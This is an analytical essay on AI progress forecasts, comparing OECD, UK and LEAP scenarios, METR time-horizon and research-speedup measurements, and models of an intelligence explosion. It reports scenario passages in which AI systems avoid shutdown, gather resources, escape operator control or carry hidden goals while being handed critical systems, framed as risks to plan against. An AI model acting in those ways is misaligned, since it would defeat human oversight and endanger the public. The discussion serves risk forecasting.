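AI is less capable at software in LEAP's moderate scenario. Managers can give it projects that last several days, and a publisher could release an AI's novel after ordinary editing. Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid advances in solar cells or fusion components, but they improve existing technology rather than revolutionize it.

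| | Slower | Middle | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI stays near its 2025 level | Tasks of hours or days (progress slows), or of about a month (progress continues) | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |
| UK | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can work alone for a month or longer in human terms | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
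| LEAP | AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take eight hours | AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days | No freelance software engineer can outperform AI |

LEAP's moderate scenario, however, includes much more progress in robotics. It has driverless taxis that can go anywhere a human driver can, and robots that can load a dishwasher in any American home as quickly as most people. In the UK's middle trajectory, robots are still uncommon outside industry. A world with excellent AI programmers and clumsy robots would therefore fit the UK's middle trajectory well, but LEAP panelists might disagree about which of their scenarios it fits.

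The UK's middle trajectory also assumes that AI automates a large part of AI research, but that each improvement brings less progress because computing power and good data run short. In the fastest trajectory, automated research leads to rapid self-improvement instead. The two trajectories could therefore look similar until shortly before they diverge.

All three sets focus on 2030, and only the UK team adds a short outlook to 2040. This limits what they can show about timelines, because someone who expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in 2032 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both choose the middle case.

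### How the teams built their scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends in the length of tasks AI can complete. They assumed that in the stall this length would double once more and then stop growing, and that in the slowdown each doubling would take 30% longer. They compared the stall to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off below the sound barrier. They compared the slowdown to antibiotics, which researchers discovered less often once they had found the easy ones.

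Hobbs and colleagues also gave arguments against their scenarios. Progress might slow because training AI to reason helps less outside mathematics and coding. But from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so a complete halt in useful new algorithms would be surprising. They concluded that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four scenarios. They assigned no probabilities, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

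At least for software, the stall scenario was out of date almost immediately. It gives AI a time horizon of four hours on software tasks at 50% reliability in mid-2030. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's measurements had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. The slowdown scenario gives a horizon of two days in mid-2030. If that means eight-hour working days, the 12 hours measured by February 2026 was already three-quarters of it.

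The UK team started in 2023 with more than 70 experts and five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how well countries would cooperate. The team combined two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty, rewrites all the scenarios and adds a more hopeful one, but it doesn't give likelihoods either.

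The UK scenarios include no plateau in AI capabilities, since even the lowest capability score means that AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026. They also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can use them to test policies. The scenarios therefore describe dangers that might arise if the government did nothing new, which makes them a poor guide to what will probably happen.

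LEAP's scenarios are shorter because panelists had to compare them in a survey. They describe what AI can do, even if laws or habits stop people from using it. An ability generally counts only if AI is at least as reliable as a professional and costs no more than paying that person for the same time.

### The dangers in each scenario

The OECD scenarios mainly describe AI's abilities rather than its harms. The UK team, by contrast, scored each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties. A high security score means AI stays under control and attackers do limited damage.

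| UK scenario | Capability | Security | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Slow progress can still be dangerous in these scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI sometimes deletes an operator's files and floods elections with false material, but defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best ones. Criminals and governments use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, avoid shutdown and cause service outages.

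The two middle stories differ mainly in what happens to workers and to relations between countries. In Augmented Growth, earlier accidents have persuaded allied countries to agree on safety standards, and people still check most of AI's work. Many workers lose skills and can't do their jobs when the AI fails. In Transformation Economy, two American companies control nearly the whole market, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work. Managers still approve major decisions but overrule AI less and less, which is an early form of gradual disempowerment.

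Take-Off resembles *AI 2027*. From 2029, the leading American AI outperforms experts at virtually everything and has hidden goals it picked up in training. Its developers dismiss the warning signs because China is close behind, and give it control of critical systems. The UK team warns that in the most extreme case the harm could threaten humanity's existence.

AI is both more capable and more secure in the two middle stories than in Open Frontier. The team chose the scores when designing the stories and did not base them on evidence about how well safety methods work, so the higher security is not a reason for optimism. None of the five stories combines middling capability with poor security. An official who used only these stories could easily conclude that loss of control comes from very fast progress or open models, and overlook the chance that a company loses control of its own middling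 AI.

The middle path may also be temporary. In its outlook to 2040, the UK team suggests that the Transformation Economy scenario could soon lead to fully automated AI research, and then to AI that vastly outperforms experts. That would be a medium timeline with a dangerous takeoff in the 2030s. A slowdown also has longer-term risks, since a sudden breakthrough could surprise institutions that had stopped expecting one, and China would be more likely to take the lead.

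In a later LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also saw about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe this century was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The institute published no matching figures for moderate progress, the scenario panelists had expected to be the most popular choice.

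### Whether LEAP's weights are probabilities

Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's progress. They didn't directly ask how likely each scenario was. The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario fits best and compare the result with the forecasts. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

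The authors first reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress would answer 30%, and so would one who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

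One of the survey's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the method because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective test. The author also thought the figures could still be called probabilities if the text made clear that they referred to the best match among three scenarios. In early December 2025 the institute went further and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. The blogger titotal helped persuade the institute to do this. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey.

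The revised wording is better because the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability of rapid progress. The two are equal if everyone will agree in 2030 about what happened. For example, someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to, should answer 23%. But panelists will probably disagree. Suppose someone expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 15% otherwise. An answer of 23% then implies only a 12% chance of rapid progress. If the two shares are 60% and 5%, the same answer implies a 33% chance.

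The wording of LEAP's question also leaves it unclear whether panelists gave the most likely share or the average share. The critic imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, the most likely share, or 51%, the probability-weighted average.

### Whether the slow scenario is too ambitious

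The same critic thought that even LEAP's slow scenario described something close to AGI. In that scenario, AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, resolve most customer complaints, and plan and book a week's holiday. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Panelists who expected AI to stay at its 2025 level had no option that matched their view, and the label "slow" might have led them to treat this much progress as the minimum.

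The author replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that adding options would lengthen the survey and make the answers less careful. Some panelists had even said AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another commenter found this hard to believe and suggested that the lowest option be no significant improvement since 2025.

By late 2026, the critic's complaint about LEAP's slow scenario looked weaker for intellectual work than for robots. In that scenario, AI rarely finds workable new solutions to difficult problems, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 went well beyond that. For household robots, the critic cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters expected similar machines in mid-2032, later than in the slow scenario.

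The missing option could still have affected the weights, since small changes in a survey can have large effects. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. The LEAP author considered this problem specific to very small probabilities. Even so, without a version of the question that includes a plateau, nobody can tell how many of the votes for "slow" reflect a belief in something slower than that scenario.

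### The panel's dates for AGI

LEAP also asked for dates beyond 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
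- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

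These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which would put the overall median around 2057. This is approximate, because median answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

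These dates are decades later than those of Lifland and colleagues, who by November thought TED-AI might well arrive before 2028. Differences in definition explain little of the gap. LEAP's standard of skill is lower, since it only requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, while TED-AI has to beat the top experts. But LEAP also requires a product on sale, a limit on its cost, and agreement among the panelists, each of which could delay the date.

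The dates also fit poorly with the panel's earlier weights. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI can rival or surpass the best human minds by the end of 2030, which is close to AGI. If the chance of that were 23%, the chance of AGI by 2039 should be higher than 20%. The mismatch may be partly because the 23% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the dates are medians. AGI also requires success in every non-physical occupation, whereas the rapid scenario only has to match events better than the other scenarios. Still, the mismatch is another reason not to treat 23% as the panel's probability of superhuman AI by 2030.

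The panel expects large effects before AGI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as changes such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, up from 32% in the first survey in 2025. They thought transformative AI, by that measure, was considerably more likely by 2040 than AGI. Many seem to expect a medium future in which AI's capability is limited, at least for a time.

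The experts disagree widely, so the median date represents few of them well. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so profession explained little of the disagreement.

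The forecasts also predate the strongest evidence for faster progress. The survey closed in May, six months before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. One forecast had nearly been reached even before the survey closed. Experts expected AI's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

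A later wave asked the panel about major risks, but it ran only from 19 May to 10 June, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported no new AGI dates from it. The institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI. Because the 2050 and 2047 dates reflect the panel's beliefs in the spring of 2026, they can't show how its members judged the evidence that persuaded Lifland and his colleagues in the autumn.

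## What measured progress says about arrival dates

Several forecasters moved their dates by years in the autumn of 2026, mostly because of new measurements by METR. Some of these measure what AI can do, and others how much it speeds up AI research. To turn either into an arrival date, a forecaster has to choose a trend, guess how long it will last, and decide what level of ability would be enough.

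### From a time horizon to a date

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon. The horizons of the leading models have grown roughly exponentially, so each doubling takes about the same time. The rest is arithmetic:

months to the target = months per doubling × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

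*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or about 6.2 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would get there in about 22 months, in September 2028, which is a short timeline. At eight months per doubling, close to the pace before 2024, it would take about 50 months, until January 2031, which is a medium one.

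The measured pace depends on which models the trend includes. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives three doubling times, each for a trend with a different starting year.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time for 6.2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 40 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 27 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 18 months |

The two later trends may overstate the pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely increased with task length between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early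 2025, as their time horizons rose from 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) to 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

However, the easy stretch can't explain everything. The figure rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is almost five doublings in 21 months, or one every four to five months.

The horizons are less certain than the pace. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size is only 1.2 doublings and would move the date by four months at the fast pace and ten at the slow one. The doubling time could also be wrong if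 METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Long horizons are also hard to compare over time. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). November's figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast. Going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would imply a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. But METR had introduced harder tasks in between, so the two horizons don't measure quite the same thing.

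The online essay *METR Time Horizons* observed early in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success, used a sizable share of computing power. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure for November, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

### Why a year-long horizon might not be enough

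An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed half the time on year-long tasks of the kind METR uses, which usually have answers that can be checked. Much research doesn't have such answers. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

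Other tests show the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmarks. In March, according to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

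In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That corresponds to a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, about three doublings short of 27 hours. At the fast pace, AI would close that gap in a year.

The gap is much larger at higher reliability. In September, Naam estimated the leading 80% horizon on benchmarks at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. If OpenAI's agents complete half of all three-hour tasks but fail a fifth of 12-minute ones, something other than length must often cause the failures. The cause might be unclear instructions or unfamiliar software, and training on longer tasks wouldn't necessarily help with either.

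AI can speed up research without doing every part of it, because a company can automate the tasks with clear answers and leave the rest to people. METR therefore also tried to measure AI's effect on progress directly.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It does accept free use of the companies' models.

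The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

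A single large jump could also look like faster progress. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a one-off improvement with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models that METR saw rule out that explanation. But when the commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fit well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a one-off jump needn't happen again the following year, while a faster pace could continue.

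METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Anthropic redacted the evidence for the 80%. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors progress faster. METR was allowed to disclose which conclusions depended on redacted material. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark calculation, but they have to trust METR about the cause.

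The acceleration may already have crossed one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. Under the company's policy, this happens when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

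### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra calculated that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. AI improves through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra used a formula in which the two matter equally, so the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. With compute fixed, her two- to threefold increase in pace would take four to nine times the labour. She raised this to about ten because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, when they estimated the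 effect of internal models on their own work.

The result depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range before the final adjustment would be about 2.7 to 4.8. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

A small randomized experiment provides more direct evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. The experiment was a pilot with one easily scored task, and it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. But a gain that large from one model to a later one makes a large total speedup from AI more plausible.

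### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025 and then much earlier in 2026.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI in 2028 | TED-AI in 2031 |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029, TED-AI in December 2030 | AC in 2032, TED-AI at the start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
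| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The group moved its dates later in December 2025, partly because it had corrected how its model treated progress before automated coding. Events in 2025 had also given little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought models might plausibly reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. They fell well short, and he saw no very large jumps even though companies had greatly increased their training.

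Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier in April 2026, partly because METR's new measurements implied faster growth and new models stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. The group also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

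In August, the group began to rely more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because it is clearer what value would correspond to AC. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at two, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for AC at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from one to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in the spring of 2028. His dates hardly changed, and he still gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

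METR's study was the biggest reason for the change in November. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which is the same figure Lifland and colleagues inferred. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

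| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues at a steady rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported speed-up keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| Each gain on the benchmark index keeps adding more speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration | During 2027 |
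| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the input comes from Anthropic. The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from a model that had just failed a test, after the group discarded nearly all of its simulations. The dates became later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, and the group had reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

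At the low end of METR's range, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast, and AI's share of the increase would amount to a speed-up of about 1.24. That would also have surprised few people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on METR's central estimate being about right.

Romeo Dean wrote one of the most detailed arguments for a medium date, but he also signed the November forecast, so he no longer supports that argument, at least if nobody deliberately slows development.

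### Doubts about arrival in 2027

Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, agrees that dates should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. Many of the changes look to him like forecasters catching up on earlier evidence they had failed to react to. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if companies did nothing to slow down.

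Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast. It conceded, however, that a true fourfold speed-up would be a reason for radically shorter timelines. Cotra's estimate of about tenfold is well above that, but she worked backwards from overall progress, so her figure can't independently confirm that progress has sped up.

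In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that a jump on one benchmark might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that companies couldn't sustain. He thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He later changed his mind. Mowshowitz reports that in November Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

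Naam remains unconvinced, partly because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The complaint is fair, because the best evidence for rapid acceleration comes from Anthropic, which redacted most of it, while OpenAI's more open data suggest much less acceleration. Anthropic may be further ahead, but outsiders can't tell from what it has published.

### How the scenarios' predictions for 2026 turned out

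| Scenario | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | In early 2026, AI makes progress on algorithms 50% faster | About right, perhaps a few months late |
| *AI 2027* | In mid-2026, China merges its AI projects into one national effort | No sign of it by August |
| *AI 2027* | China's best models are about six months behind | About four months behind on a benchmark index |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | In the first half of 2026, the four largest American AI companies approach $100 billion in yearly revenue | Somewhat too low |
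| *A Medium Scenario* | By summer 2026, AI agents are about as reliable as people | Too early |

*AI 2027* made good predictions about coding. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so improving them 50% faster would make overall progress about 25% faster. The AI Futures Project's estimate for May 2026 was 20%. When the group checked a wider set of predictions, it found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in April and 70–90% in August. By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, although the group was assessing its own predictions and had not shown that everything else had caught up.

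Dean's revenue forecast was a little low, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion a year by July. His larger error was about AI research, which AI speeds up by only 40% in early 2030 in his story. If METR's central estimate is right, the speedup had already passed 40% more than three years earlier.

However, Dean correctly predicted that AI would do much worse on real software work than on benchmarks. In his story, the realistic horizon is eight hours in early 2030. The 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents would grow from 12 minutes to eight hours by then if it doubled about every seven and a half months. His timetable is therefore still plausible on the measure least favourable to AI.

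*A Medium Scenario* got the order of events wrong. In the scenario, agents become reliable, and then progress on difficult problems stalls. In reality, AI solved famous problems in mathematics while Hong was still finding that the best models fell short of an ordinary employee's standard. The drop-in worker, which the scenario places in the spring of 2027, could still arrive on time.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that forecasters generally underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, a level the two companies passed by July. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

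Todd made the same mistake himself, although he was more optimistic about AI than most. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, would be 32% by the end of the year. It had reached 94% by September.

This record is a reason to move the expert panels' dates earlier, but not to accept the earliest forecasts unchanged. Revenue and mathematics scores are also easier to improve than research judgement, so errors in forecasting them may be weak evidence about when AI will be able to run a laboratory.

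### How much weight a medium date deserves

A medium date is no longer the best central estimate for automated AI research, but it remains a serious possibility. It could be right if the true figure for Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range, if horizons return to doubling every eight months, or if research judgement improves much more slowly than coding, all of which are plausible. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates by years in both directions within twenty months, which is a reason to keep a wide range.

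If companies go as fast as they can, a roughly one in four chance that SAR arrives in 2030 or later seems reasonable, though this is a judgement rather than the output of a model. It fits Mowshowitz's view that failing to get close by the end of 2028 would be surprising but not shocking, and it gives some weight to experts who expect slower progress, despite their poor record. The chance should be higher for TED-AI, which also has to master fields where feedback is slow. It should be higher still if governments or companies might deliberately limit the pace, since the November forecasts assume they won't.

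## How long the step from automated research to superintelligence would take

Once a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists, superintelligence might follow within months or take more than a decade, depending mostly on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, on the chips it already has, and those researchers then improve the software again. Better chips would also help, but they take years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can deploy an improved model almost immediately.

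The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

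### The feedback equation

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple version of the loop in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on them takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the AI researchers now think twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. This can't happen, partly because each improvement is harder to find than the last. A realistic model needs to include both the growing workforce, which speeds up progress, and the growing difficulty, which slows it down.

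Most recent models use an equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the work it does per unit of computing power, and let E be research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much faster progress becomes when research effort (E) grows, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software (A) improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

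The ratio λ/β is called r, or the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and progress gradually slows. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 2^(1−r) if β is 1. The table applies this formula to a first doubling that takes six months.

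| r | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.1 months | 39 months | About 15 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 1.7 months | About 35 months |
| 1.9 | 1.7 months | 16 hours | About 13 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to get from a SAR to superintelligence, so these figures are not forecasts of how long the takeoff would last.

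The starting pace matters as much as r. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers could immediately make progress much faster. If progress became ten times as fast, the first doubling would take 18 days instead of six months, and every other time in the table would also shrink tenfold. Even at r = 0.7, ten doublings would then take only 18 months. If r is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating on its own, but it can still be very fast for a short period.

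### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every 9.0 months, while the number of researchers at leading AI companies doubles about every 9.7 months. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an r of 1.07.

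Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published earlier estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), as did Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli compares these with a chess-based estimate by Erdil and colleagues and one by Davidson and Tom Houlden.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
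|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | Not given | 1–4 | Several fields |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and got an r of about 1.4. Assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, they calculated that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The calculation also assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks.

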